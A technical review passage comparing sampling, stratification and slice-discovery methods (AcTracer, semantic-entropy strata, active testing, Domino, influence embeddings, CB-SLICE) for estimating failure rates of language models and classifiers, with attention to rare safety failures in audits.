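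AcTracer takes two labels from each cluster, then uses a version of Carpentier and Munos's confidence-bound rule to choose the cluster for each further label. The rule adds an allowance for uncertainty to each cluster's measured spread. With a budget of 385 labels and the setting that Huang and colleagues give, the allowance is about 10.5 divided by the square root of the number of labels in the cluster. This is very large compared with the standard deviation of yes-or-no labels, which is at most about 0.5.

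Suppose there are 20 clusters, and the model gets half the questions right in ten of them and every question right in the other ten. With 385 labels, AcTracer would give the first ten clusters 20 or 21 labels each and the other ten 18 each, whereas perfect Neyman allocation would give the other ten none. AcTracer's allocation is therefore close to an equal split, which matches proportional allocation when clusters are equal in size. TS-Neyman, the rule from Morikawa and colleagues that replaces the allowance with random draws, would be a natural substitute.

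Within the chosen cluster, AcTracer selects questions using the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to each token it wrote. Because an answer can have thousands of tokens, AcTracer computes four summaries of these probabilities, such as the mean and the maximum, and keeps the one that varies most across questions. When Llama 2 answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, its first-token confidence was always below 0.006 and barely differed between questions, while its mean confidence varied much more. AcTracer then picks the question that brings the confidence scores in the sample closest to those in the whole cluster.

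### Results in 32 settings

Huang and colleagues used seven datasets of 164 to 17,944 questions, covering general knowledge, exams, mathematics, truthfulness and programming. They scored TruthfulQA answers separately for truthfulness and informativeness, so it counted as two of the eight settings. They tested Llama 2 on the six language settings, Code Llama on the two programming settings, and Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 on all eight. These models are old by the standards of December 2026, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the newest, Phi-4, from late 2024.

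Huang and colleagues ran every method ten times for budgets from 5% to 50% of each dataset and took the median error as a fraction of the true score. They then measured the area under the curve of error against budget, where a smaller area means less error overall.

AcTracer had the lowest area in 26 of the 32 settings. On AGIEval, a set of 3,852 exam questions, its area for Llama 2 was 0.0101, and the next best method's was 0.0152. These areas correspond to average errors of about 2.2% and 3.4% of the true score over the range of budgets. However, AcTracer led by less than 10% in nine of the 26 settings, and with only ten runs per budget, chance could easily change an area by that much.

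Three of the six losses were on TruthfulQA. For Llama 2's truthfulness, AcTracer's area was 0.0232, the fourth best of six methods, while the best method's was 0.0111. Huang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness and general performance may involve different patterns of activations and confidence, which may also vary between models. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which activations vary most, and in Llama 2 those directions may have little to do with truthfulness. For Qwen2.5's truthfulness, AcTracer's area was less than half that of the best alternative. TruthfulQA is the setting closest to an audit for dishonesty, and a developer could not tell from these results whether AcTracer would help with a new model.

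### The missing comparison with uniform sampling

Huang and colleagues compared AcTracer with five other methods, none of which was plain uniform sampling. Four of the five come from research on earlier neural networks, mainly classifiers. Cross-entropy sampling (2019) chooses test items so that neuron activity in the last layer has the same distribution in the sample as in the full test set. A second method from the same work divides items into strata by the model's confidence. PACE (2020) searches for the most representative items. The fourth method, taken from DeepSample (2024), a comparison of many ways of choosing test items, samples items with unequal probabilities based on how surprising their neuron activity is. The fifth was designed for language models and clusters items by embeddings of the output text.

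Some of these methods worked badly on language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, PACE had an area of 0.2123 for Code Llama, seven times AcTracer's. PACE did best of all the methods on Llama 2's truthfulness, however. Outperforming such methods is weak evidence that AcTracer is better than uniform sampling.

A calculation can partly fill the gap. With n labels from N questions and a true accuracy of a, the median relative error of uniform sampling is about

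0.67 × √((1 − a)(N − n)/(anN)).

For a model that answers 30% of AGIEval correctly, uniform sampling would give an area of about 0.014. AcTracer's 0.0101 would be clearly better, but the next best method's 0.0152 would be slightly worse. At 40% accuracy, the area for uniform sampling would be 0.011, and AcTracer's lead would shrink to about 10%.

### Which parts of AcTracer mattered

Huang and colleagues also tested the system with one part removed at a time. The number of clusters mattered most. Fixing it at eight, instead of choosing it with the elbow method, raised the area by 33% to 128% on average, depending on the model.

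Choosing clusters at random instead of by the confidence-bound rule made the results worse in 26 of 32 settings, but by more than half in only three. Much of the rule's benefit may come from fixing the number of labels per cluster, which random choice leaves to chance. Proportional allocation would also fix that number, without needing a pilot.

Picking questions at random within clusters, instead of matching confidence scores, had erratic effects. It made the area for Qwen2.5's truthfulness five times as large but reduced Llama 2's by 16%. Some of the published figures are also doubtful. Phi-4's eight areas without confidence matching are identical to its eight with last-layer activations, so one set is probably a copying error. Seven of Llama 3's eight areas without confidence matching equal the corresponding areas for Llama 2 and Code Llama without the confidence-bound rule.

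Using the last layer instead of the middle one raised the area by about 22% on average, but lowered it in nine of the 32 settings, three of which involve the doubtful Phi-4 figures. With Qwen2.5, the last layer doubled the area for truthfulness and cut it by 30% for informativeness, although both scores concern answers to the same questions. The best layer can depend on what the grader measures, so an audit with several graders might need a different clustering for each.

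The method would also be slow on real traffic. Huang and colleagues estimate that its running time grows at worst with the cube of the number of items, which they consider acceptable for benchmarks of up to about 10,000 items. Two million conversations could take eight million times as long as 10,000. They suggest ordinary k-means as a faster option, or stratifying by the model's confidence when computing power is very limited.

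### Strata from a smaller model's uncertainty

Liu, Liu and colleagues make two objections to AcTracer. Outsiders who use a model through an API usually cannot see its activations, and matching confidence scores does not give an unbiased estimate, which requires every question to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Once AcTracer has formed its clusters, every later step is deterministic. Its first pick in a cluster is always a question with about the median confidence. If a model fails mainly when it is unusually confident, a small sample will miss those failures, and rerunning the procedure on the same clusters will produce the same sample.

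Their own method, published in May 2026, draws questions at random within each stratum and needs no activations. A smaller, cheaper model answers every question ten times, and the program groups the answers by meaning. The *semantic entropy* of a question is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they diverge. The method puts questions with zero entropy in one stratum, then sorts the rest by entropy and splits them into four strata of equal size.

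Each stratum receives labels in proportion to its size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is a guess at the larger model's spread, and 0.75 is the smoothing constant. Since the square root lies between 0 and 0.5, one stratum's sampling rate can be at most 5/3 of another's. In the earlier example, by contrast, the ideal rate in stratum C was 14 times that in stratum A.

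Liu and colleagues tested the method on three text benchmarks and one that combines text and images, running 3,000 simulated audits for each number of labels. The larger models included GPT-5.4, and the smaller model was GPT-5.4 Nano. With 70 labels, the method's squared error was up to 28% lower than that of uniform sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 academic questions, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen uniformly.

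They also compared ways of splitting the labels among the same five strata. The next table gives the average squared error on MMLU-Redux for budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

| Allocation | Squared error relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to size | 91.4% |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Size times predicted spread plus 0.75 | 83.7% |
| Perfect Neyman | 82.8% |

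Differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. With 100 labels, the paper's rule even did better than perfect Neyman allocation (80.7% against 85.7%). But using the smaller model's answers seems to have achieved most of the gain available from these strata. That gain was modest, since even perfect knowledge of the spreads cut the error by only 17%. Using eight strata instead of five did not improve the result.

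These tests covered only questions whose answers a program can check. In a safety audit, if the smaller model gave the same harmful answer ten times, the semantic entropy would be zero and the conversation would fall in the stratum with the lowest sampling rate. The method would also require 20 million extra replies for two million conversations.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compared predicted errors with internal representations as a basis for strata when estimating an image classifier's errors. Under proportional allocation, strata based on a larger model's predictions generally gave the most precise estimates, followed by strata based on the classifier's own predictions, and then strata based on its embeddings (its internal representations of the images). Neyman allocation produced much larger gains on some tasks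 but did worse than the baseline on others. It always improved on the baseline when the error predictor was trained on labeled data like the test data.

### Weighting each item separately

Most active testing methods give each item its own probability of selection instead of using strata. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made this computationally practical for language models by using a small model to guide the selection, without retraining it during the test.

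The standard estimator, LURE, corrects for uneven selection by weighting each label. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, give the weight of the mth label out of M, from a pool of N items, as

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the item's chance of selection at that step. Under uniform sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than the sample, the weight is close to the one in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, so an item with a tenth of the uniform chance counts for about ten times as much. The weighted average is unbiased. It would also be more precise than uniform sampling if the chances were proportional to the true errors, which the tester does not know.

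Liu and colleagues adapted this estimator to written answers, using the smaller model's token-by-token uncertainty in one version and semantic entropy in another. With 100 labels, neither version beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this result to the estimator's weights. When the smaller model is confident about a question that the larger one gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected but gets a huge weight if it is.

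The problem could be severe for rare failures. Suppose two million conversations include 200 failures, and the developer audits 10,000 conversations. A smaller model's scores give 180 of the failures ten times the uniform chance of selection and the other 20 one-twentieth of the uniform chance. The audit then finds nine failures on average, compared with one under uniform sampling. But the variance of the estimate is about twice as high, because roughly one audit in 200 includes one of those 20 failures, which then counts as 4,000 failures in the estimate.

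Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix some uniform sampling into the selection so that no item's chance of being selected falls too close to zero. They also reduce noise by using a cheap model to predict every label, much as prediction-powered inference does. In their tests on tabular data and images, this method improved on LURE. The active surrogate estimator instead predicts the error for every item and averages the predictions. It has no extreme weights, but its estimate is biased if the predictions are wrong, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find failures that the predictor misses.

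### Activations and text in other trials

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, compared selecting benchmark questions by activations with selecting them at random. They used ten models that had already answered a whole benchmark, and recorded each model's last-layer activations at the end of each answer. They trained a network to compress the activations to 32 numbers useful for predicting whether the answer was correct, averaged these numbers across the ten models for each question, and clustered the questions by the averages. A new model then answered one question per cluster, and a regression predicted its score on the rest.

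On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, sampling ten questions by cluster gave a mean error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for random selection. Averaged over five benchmarks, the error was 2.8 points with 100 questions, compared with 3.3 for random selection, and 2.1 with 200 questions, compared with 2.3. The regression probably accounts for part of the advantage, because random selection's error of 12.2 points is close to what a plain average of ten yes-or-no scores would give.

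The strongest pattern in the compressed activations correlated with question difficulty at about 0.46. The activations also separated types of task among questions of similar difficulty. But the compression relied on labels showing whether each of ten models had correctly answered most of the questions in each benchmark, and a developer looking for a failure it has not yet identified has no comparable labels.

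Selection by text can also beat random choice. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, tested 18 models on 35 benchmarks and used only text embeddings to choose prompts. Their method tries to choose a sample that contains a close match for every prompt in the pool. With 80 prompts, the average relative error in a model's overall score was 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random selection and 8.0% for k-means on the same embeddings. With 160 prompts, k-means did worse than random selection (12.4% against 8.3%), so how a method uses the embeddings can matter a great deal. The embedded text included correct answers and scoring details, which real conversations lack.

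*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) compares activations with text embeddings for choosing training data. Clusters of text embeddings from 50,000 reasoning examples had silhouette scores so low that, by a standard guide, they had no substantial structure. A model trained on examples selected through activations did better than one trained on a text cluster. This is evidence in favor of activations, but examples that are useful for training may not resemble conversations in which a model misbehaves.

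The closest trial to a safety audit used only text. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Each model answered every prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate run. In the first run, Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe answers to 4,923 of the prompts. In the second run, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 790 of those 4,923.

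A classifier used only results from the first run to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answers, based on their wording and embeddings. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed. For Gemma 3n E4B, which gave unsafe answers only 0.63% of the time, the top tenth contained 18.7%. A simpler ranking by similarity to prompts that had already failed did almost as well for Qwen. The grader agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 answers. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test real traffic.

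The same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe responses, which limits what AcTracer's activations can reveal. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plotted 1,024 responses to each of three prompts by their average last-layer activations. Safe and unsafe responses formed well-separated clusters for two prompts and overlapped more for the third. Activations from just before the first output token would be the same for all 1,024 responses to a prompt, so they could reflect only how likely the prompt is to produce an unsafe response. Activations from the response itself can separate safe from unsafe responses, but the paper attributes this separation to differences in meaning, which text embeddings might also capture.

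### Failures at 10 per 100,000

If failures occur at a rate of 10 per 100,000, standard benchmarks are too small to contain a useful number of them. AGIEval would contain 0.4 failures on average, and the largest dataset in the AcTracer trial would contain about two.

Rare failures also give an adaptive method much less information to guide its sampling. If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, a few labels from each cluster begin to show which clusters are hard. At 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, an audit of 3,000 usually finds none, and AcTracer's rule would then divide the labels evenly among its equal-sized clusters.

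The 9% reduction in squared error from proportional allocation would also nearly disappear, because the reduction cannot exceed the highest failure rate in any stratum.

Benchmarks can still reveal weaknesses in a design, such as AcTracer's sensitivity to the layer or the instability of importance weights. But the size of the gain depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across the strata. For a rare failure, the variance under perfect Neyman allocation, divided by the variance under uniform sampling, is about

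(sum of √(Wₕfₕ))²,

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of traffic and fₕ is its share of the failures. Suppose a developer splits traffic into two strata, and the riskier tenth holds 25.4% of the failures, as in the text ranking for Qwen. The formula gives 0.96, so the variance falls by only 4%, even though an audit of that tenth would find failures 2.5 times as often as a uniform audit. To halve the variance, the riskier tenth would have to hold 80% of the failures.

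A developer could measure these shares for a known failure by adding a few hundred confirmed cases to a large sample of ordinary traffic, then clustering the same conversations by activations and by text, without using the failure labels in either clustering. The developer could then use the formula to find which clusters could make an estimate more precise, and by how much at most, before paying for a full audit.

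## Slice-discovery experiments and human studies

Slice discovery starts with errors that someone has already labeled and searches for groups that contain many of them. But a developer who stratifies an audit has to form the groups before most of the labels exist. Slice-discovery methods can still help after a first batch of conversations has been labeled. Researchers have tested these methods on more than a thousand models with known weaknesses.

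*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) defines slice discovery for a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label. The classifier underperforms on a slice if its accuracy there is lower than its accuracy on all other inputs by more than a chosen margin. A slice-discovery method takes the classifier and a set of inputs with their true labels, and returns rules that each select a group of inputs. The method succeeds if every real slice has at least one rule for which more than a chosen share of the selected inputs belong to that slice.

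This definition does not require a rule to find most of a slice. If a classifier does badly on 1,000 photos taken at night, a rule that selects ten of them and nothing else succeeds. Ten photos may be enough to show a developer what is going wrong, but they give little information about how common the problem is. Unlike strata, slices can also overlap, and the rules may use each input's true label, which an auditor does not have for unchecked conversations.

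### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Interest in slices grew partly out of medicine, where one diagnosis can cover very different cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) give the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers solid and subsolid tumors, some central and some peripheral. A model can do well on the label as a whole but badly on one kind of tumor, a problem they call *hidden stratification*. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Such a gap barely lowers the overall score when the subset is small. If accuracy is 20 points lower on a subset with 3% of cases, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

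In one well-known case, models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often erred on X-rays without a drain, where a missed diagnosis could be fatal because the patient may not have been treated yet.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured hidden stratification by having experts label subgroups in advance, having a reviewer look through the errors for patterns, and clustering the images with an algorithm. Experts label only the subgroups they think of, and a reviewer needs errors to look through, so clustering is closest to an audit for unknown failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata developers have. The same is probably true of chat logs, where a developer may know a user's country and subscription but not what makes the model lie.

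According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, hidden stratification occurs particularly in subsets with few cases, but poor labels and subtle distinguishing features can also cause it. Auditing some clusters more heavily than others could help most when small groups have high failure rates, but k-means often merges these groups into larger clusters.

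Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, tested GEORGE, a method close to the activation-cluster proposal. It clusters a trained classifier's activations within each class, then retrains the classifier to do better on its worst clusters. On four datasets, the clusters gave a useful approximation of the classifier's performance on its worst real subclass. GEORGE needs the true class of every input but no subclass labels.

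### Domino and the 1,235 planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino to use known errors more directly. It converts each input into an embedding and fits a *mixture model*, which describes the data as a blend of groups. Each group has a center and a spread in embedding space, its own mix of true labels, and its own mix of predictions. The program repeatedly assigns inputs to the groups that describe them best, then updates each group's description to match its members. An input's fit to a group is the product

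(group's share of inputs) × P(embedding) × P(true label)^γ × P(prediction)^γ,

where the last three terms are probabilities within that group.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10, so if an input's true label is twice as common in one group as in another, that difference alone favors the first group by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the true labels.

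A simpler approach is to add each input's error to its embedding as one more number and run ordinary clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because the rest of the embedding outweighed the single number. An auditor who added a grader's score to 4,096 activations and ran k-means would probably have the same problem.

Domino tested its method on 1,235 cases, each using a classifier with a known weakness, trained on photos, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. In 202 cases, the weak slice was a rare subclass that made up 1% to 10% of its class. In 706, the training data contained a misleading correlation, like the one between collapsed lungs and chest drains. In the other 327, one subclass had many wrong labels. The method found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

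Some of the other 64% may not be failures of the method. A trained classifier can have weak spots that nobody planted, and Domino may have reported those instead. Still, an audit that finds no slices is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weak slice. If the method finds such a slice 36% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 39%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend that developers keep running standard evaluations on representative data. An audit could do this by reserving part of its review for conversations sampled uniformly at random.

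Domino generally did worse on rare slices than on the other two types, which Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. In later reruns on the same test cases, *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar ranking for photos and X-rays, but *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that Domino did better on rare slices than on correlations. The table gives the share of the top ten items in Domino's groups that belonged to the planted slice.

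| Rerun of Domino | Rare | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, photos | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, X-rays | 39% | 60% | 58% |
| Yu and colleagues | 53% | 36% | 52% |

None of these figures applies to failures as rare as those in a safety audit. The rarest planted slices made up about 1% of their class, whereas a failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations makes up 0.01% of traffic. A uniform random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one such failure on average, too few for any method to find a pattern.

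Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared embeddings and found evidence against using a model's own activations. For trained photo classifiers, embeddings from two outside models, one trained on images with captions and the other on images alone, recovered slices better than the classifier's own last-layer activations, by nearly 15 percentage points on the top-ten measure. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains somewhere, so its activations can separate X-rays with drains from those without. On X-rays, the classifier's own activations were again competitive for correlation slices but were the worst option for the other two types.

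*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this happens because training makes networks insensitive to details that don't matter for their task. If a classifier ignores a feature, its activations barely reflect it, so clustering them cannot isolate the failures associated with that feature. Activations may therefore be better at revealing failures that follow a cue the model uses, such as giving in whenever a user claims to be an expert, than failures caused by something the model overlooks. However, the photo classifiers were small networks trained from scratch on one narrow question. A language model needs much more information to predict text, so its activations may compare more favorably with outside embeddings.

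### Errors that share a cause

Domino's groups contain similar inputs with similar errors. Wang and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the errors in a slice be "wrong for the same reason", and they look for the reason in the training data. The *influence* of a training example on a test example is an estimate of how much the model's error on the test example would change if developers removed the training example and retrained. The formula is

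influence = g(train)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(test),

where g is the gradient of the model's error on an example, and H is a matrix that describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters change. Two errors count as having the same cause if the same training examples influenced both, in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Wang and colleagues compress the list of training examples' influences, which has one number per training example, into an *influence embedding* of 100 numbers, then cluster the embeddings with k-means. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other.

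A simplified case shows how this differs from clustering activations. If the method considers only the model's last layer and leaves out H, the similarity between two inputs is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′],

where y is the true label written as zeros and a one, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the last-layer activation. Suppose there are two possible labels and the model gives the correct one a probability of only 10% on two inputs of the same class. Each has an error of (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. For a third input of that class, the model gives the correct label 95%, an error of (0.05, −0.05), and the first factor between it and either of the others is 0.09. Even if all three pairs have equally similar activations, the two mistakes are 18 times as similar to each other as to the correct answer. Clustering by activations uses only the second factor. The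 first requires the true label, so a developer cannot compute influence embeddings of this kind for conversations that nobody has graded.

Clustering influence embeddings outperformed Domino in 1,219 of the 1,235 test cases. For rare slices in photos, 65% of its top ten items belonged to the planted slice, compared with 40% of Domino's.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to models without planted slices. In an image classifier, it grouped misclassified vine snakes with misclassified analog clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. Grouping the images by subject would probably have separated these errors, even though they had a common cause. In a news classifier, the method found a group of 139 articles labeled "science and technology" that the model almost always classified as "business".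 Many of the articles were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong. A similar group in an audit would be a reason to check the grader. Wang and colleagues note that the method can only find kinds of errors that already appear in the labeled data.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) connects slices to the model's own inference by using *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size and wing color, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Researchers can switch a concept on or off and measure how much the prediction changes. CB-SLICE picks the concepts that most affect predictions on the misclassified examples, groups those examples by the model's scores for these concepts, and switches concepts again to find which ones define each group.

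The next table shows the share of the top ten items that belonged to the planted slice in four datasets, for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages.

| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| K-means | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |

K-means is the only method in the table that uses neither true labels nor errors, and Konforti and colleagues give this as a likely reason for its poor results. An audit that clusters unlabeled activations also lacks this information. The test may understate the value of k-means for stratification, because it used between two and 20 clusters and scored only the ten items that fit a cluster best. Strata can be useful if failure rates differ between them, even when no cluster consists mainly of failures.

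The bird dataset shows why the cause matters. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed over water, even though most land birds in the training photos appear on land. CB-SLICE found that many of the errors occurred when the model misclassified a land bird as medium-sized, a trait that belonged to water birds about 94% of the time. In the digit data, where the model had to add two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE also found an unplanned failure in which the model misclassified a "3" on the right as a "2".

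CB-SLICE requires a model with a concept bottleneck and training data with concept labels. Konforti and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. Chat models have no such bottleneck. A developer could try similar interventions on sparse autoencoder features, but these are much harder to name reliably.

### What people conclude from a slice

Someone has to interpret a slice before a developer can act on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people interpret slices correctly. The 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. The model's task was to detect objects in everyday photos, and the study used five of those objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

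For each object, the researchers took four slices from Domino, four from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the model's errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices. Three participants saw each slice without knowing its source. They each looked at 20 photos from the slice, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked which photos fit the description.

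The researchers then checked each description by searching photos of the relevant object for up to 40 that matched and measuring the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photos to check.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photos matching the description, out of 20 |
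|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Descriptions of slices from both tools matched significantly more photos than descriptions of random errors did, but only Domino's were significantly more likely to be correct. Since a third of the descriptions of random errors were correct, reading a sample of failures is a reasonable starting point. With only 15 participants and five objects, the study is weak evidence of how well these tools would work in other settings.

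Participants found it easier to describe slices from either tool than random errors. However, how many photos a description matched was not significantly associated with whether it was correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two tools' slices. All three participants gave the same description for only a quarter of these slices, and they gave three different ones for 30%.

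Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools mislead people because the tools select for errors. For example, an audited model might fail in 2% of conversations on every subject, including 40 of 2,000 conversations about tax. A tool might group 16 of those 40 failures with four similar harmless conversations. An auditor who reads the group would see an 80% failure rate and a common subject, and wrongly conclude that the model is unreliable on tax. The model does fail on most of that group, but it does no worse on tax overall than on other subjects. Acting on the auditor's conclusion could waste a round of retraining or direct the next audit to the wrong conversations.

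The remedy is to test the description on examples the tool did not select. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer for this step. It uses a language model to turn a phrase from the user into a yes-or-no question and answer it for every text in a dataset. In their example, a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but the language model can recognize many of them.

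In the tax example, the developer could use such a tool to find the 2,000 tax conversations, audit a random 200 of them, and compare their failure rate with that of 200 other conversations. Each sample would contain about four failures. Johnson and colleagues also propose searching for counterexamples, cases that fit the description but that the model handles well.

### Groups for inputs without labels

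In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted Domino for medical models already in use, where true labels may not be available. They removed the true label from the mixture model and kept the embedding and the prediction. They fitted 15 groups on one set of images, sorted a separate test set into them, and used the test labels to measure accuracy in each group.

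The classifier had to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was around 90% on most of the discovered groups but below 60% on some. Grouping by recorded traits such as age, sex and other illnesses did not reveal any groups with accuracy that low, and the discovered groups aligned poorly with those traits. In a test with artificial marks added to the X-rays, the method exposed accuracy gaps caused by a mark that was not recorded in the data used for ordinary subgroup analysis.

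The most extreme result came from a skin-cancer classifier that was 5% accurate on a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so it must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. The group made up about 1% of the test images, so the method can find a weak spot of that size without labels. But the method groups images partly by the classifier's prediction, and few lesions in the dataset were malignant. Any group made up mostly of "malignant" predictions would contain many false alarms, even if the images had nothing else in common. Some of the method's advantage over grouping by age and sex may therefore come from using the prediction. An auditor can legitimately use predictions too, since a grader's score or the model's confidence is available before anyone checks a conversation.

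Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, directly compared slice discovery with confidence on text. They trained three language models released between 2018 and 2020 on nine classification tasks, including grammar, sentiment and toxicity. Their method, Edisa, fits a mixture model with 128 groups to the model's embedding of each text, its confidence, and the distance between its prediction and the true label. When Edisa sorts new texts without labels, it averages over the possible labels. It flags every text that falls in a low-accuracy group. The table shows the share of flagged texts that the model had misclassified, averaged over the nine tasks.

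| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| Texts with the lowest confidence | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| Domino | 51% | 47% | 38% |
| Random texts | 31% | 32% | 18% |

Domino did no better than picking the texts on which the model was least confident, which requires no clustering. Edisa did better than both, but its lead over the low-confidence method shrank from 12 points for BERT to four for ELECTRA, the most accurate of the three models. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few errors for Edisa to learn from. A deployed model that fails in one conversation in 10,000 would provide far fewer errors.

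Embeddings did add information on the grammar task. When Edisa used confidence alone, 45% of the texts it flagged were errors, compared with 63% when it also used the embeddings and the distance from the true label. But the share fell from 63% to 40% when Hua and colleagues gave that distance ten times as much weight, which made the groups depend heavily on information that is missing for new texts.

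Edisa also needed a lot of labeled data. Its performance dropped sharply when the labeled set was smaller than the set of new texts, and Hua and colleagues recommend making the labeled set at least twice as large. By that ratio, two million new conversations would require at least four million labeled ones. But the ratio is a rule of thumb from small datasets, and the number of errors in the labeled set probably matters more.

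An auditor who has already found a few cases of a failure can focus on labeling conversations near the boundary of the slice, the group of similar failures. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on online comments. A person labels a few comments as inside or outside a slice, a small classifier learns from the labels, and the program chooses the next comment for the person to label. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about generally worked better than choosing varied or random ones.

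One experiment compared activations from the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoder features, using two kinds of classifier. The table gives the best accuracy for one slice, the comments that had drawn disagreement.

| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Activations | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
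| Autoencoder features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Autoencoder features | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result used 2% of the 12,504 available labels. Raw activations did best with a neural network, which needed careful tuning, while autoencoder features did better with the simpler linear classifier, so neither representation was consistently better. The program could learn slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, from a few hundred labels. It made little progress on some slices defined by readers' reactions, even with nearly 1,000 labels.

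Although the method is called slice discovery, the person labeling has to know what belongs in the slice. Accuracy would be a poor measure for a rare failure. If a slice contains one conversation in 1,000, a classifier that places every conversation outside it is 99.9% accurate. A better test for an audit is how many of the conversations placed inside the slice are real failures, and how many failures remain outside. Because the program selects uncertain cases for labeling, the labels are a biased sample, and a developer who wants to estimate how common the failure is has to draw new conversations at random.

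### Confirming a group on fresh data

Groups chosen for their high failure rates look worse than they are, even if the grader is perfect. Suppose 10,000 audited conversations fall into 500 groups of 20, and the true failure rate is 1% in every group. By chance, about eight groups will contain two or more failures, so their measured failure rates will be at least 10%. A developer who ranks the groups by failure rate will find these eight at the top of the list and may well find something in common among the conversations in each group.

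The inflation is worse if the method also uses the errors to set the cluster boundaries. In Wang and colleagues' news example, nine of the 25 clusters together contained 452 articles, and the classifier's accuracy on them was only 3%. The method had used the labels of these same articles to form the clusters. It therefore gathered most of the 475 errors together, but we can't infer from the 3% how often the classifier would fail on new articles of those kinds.

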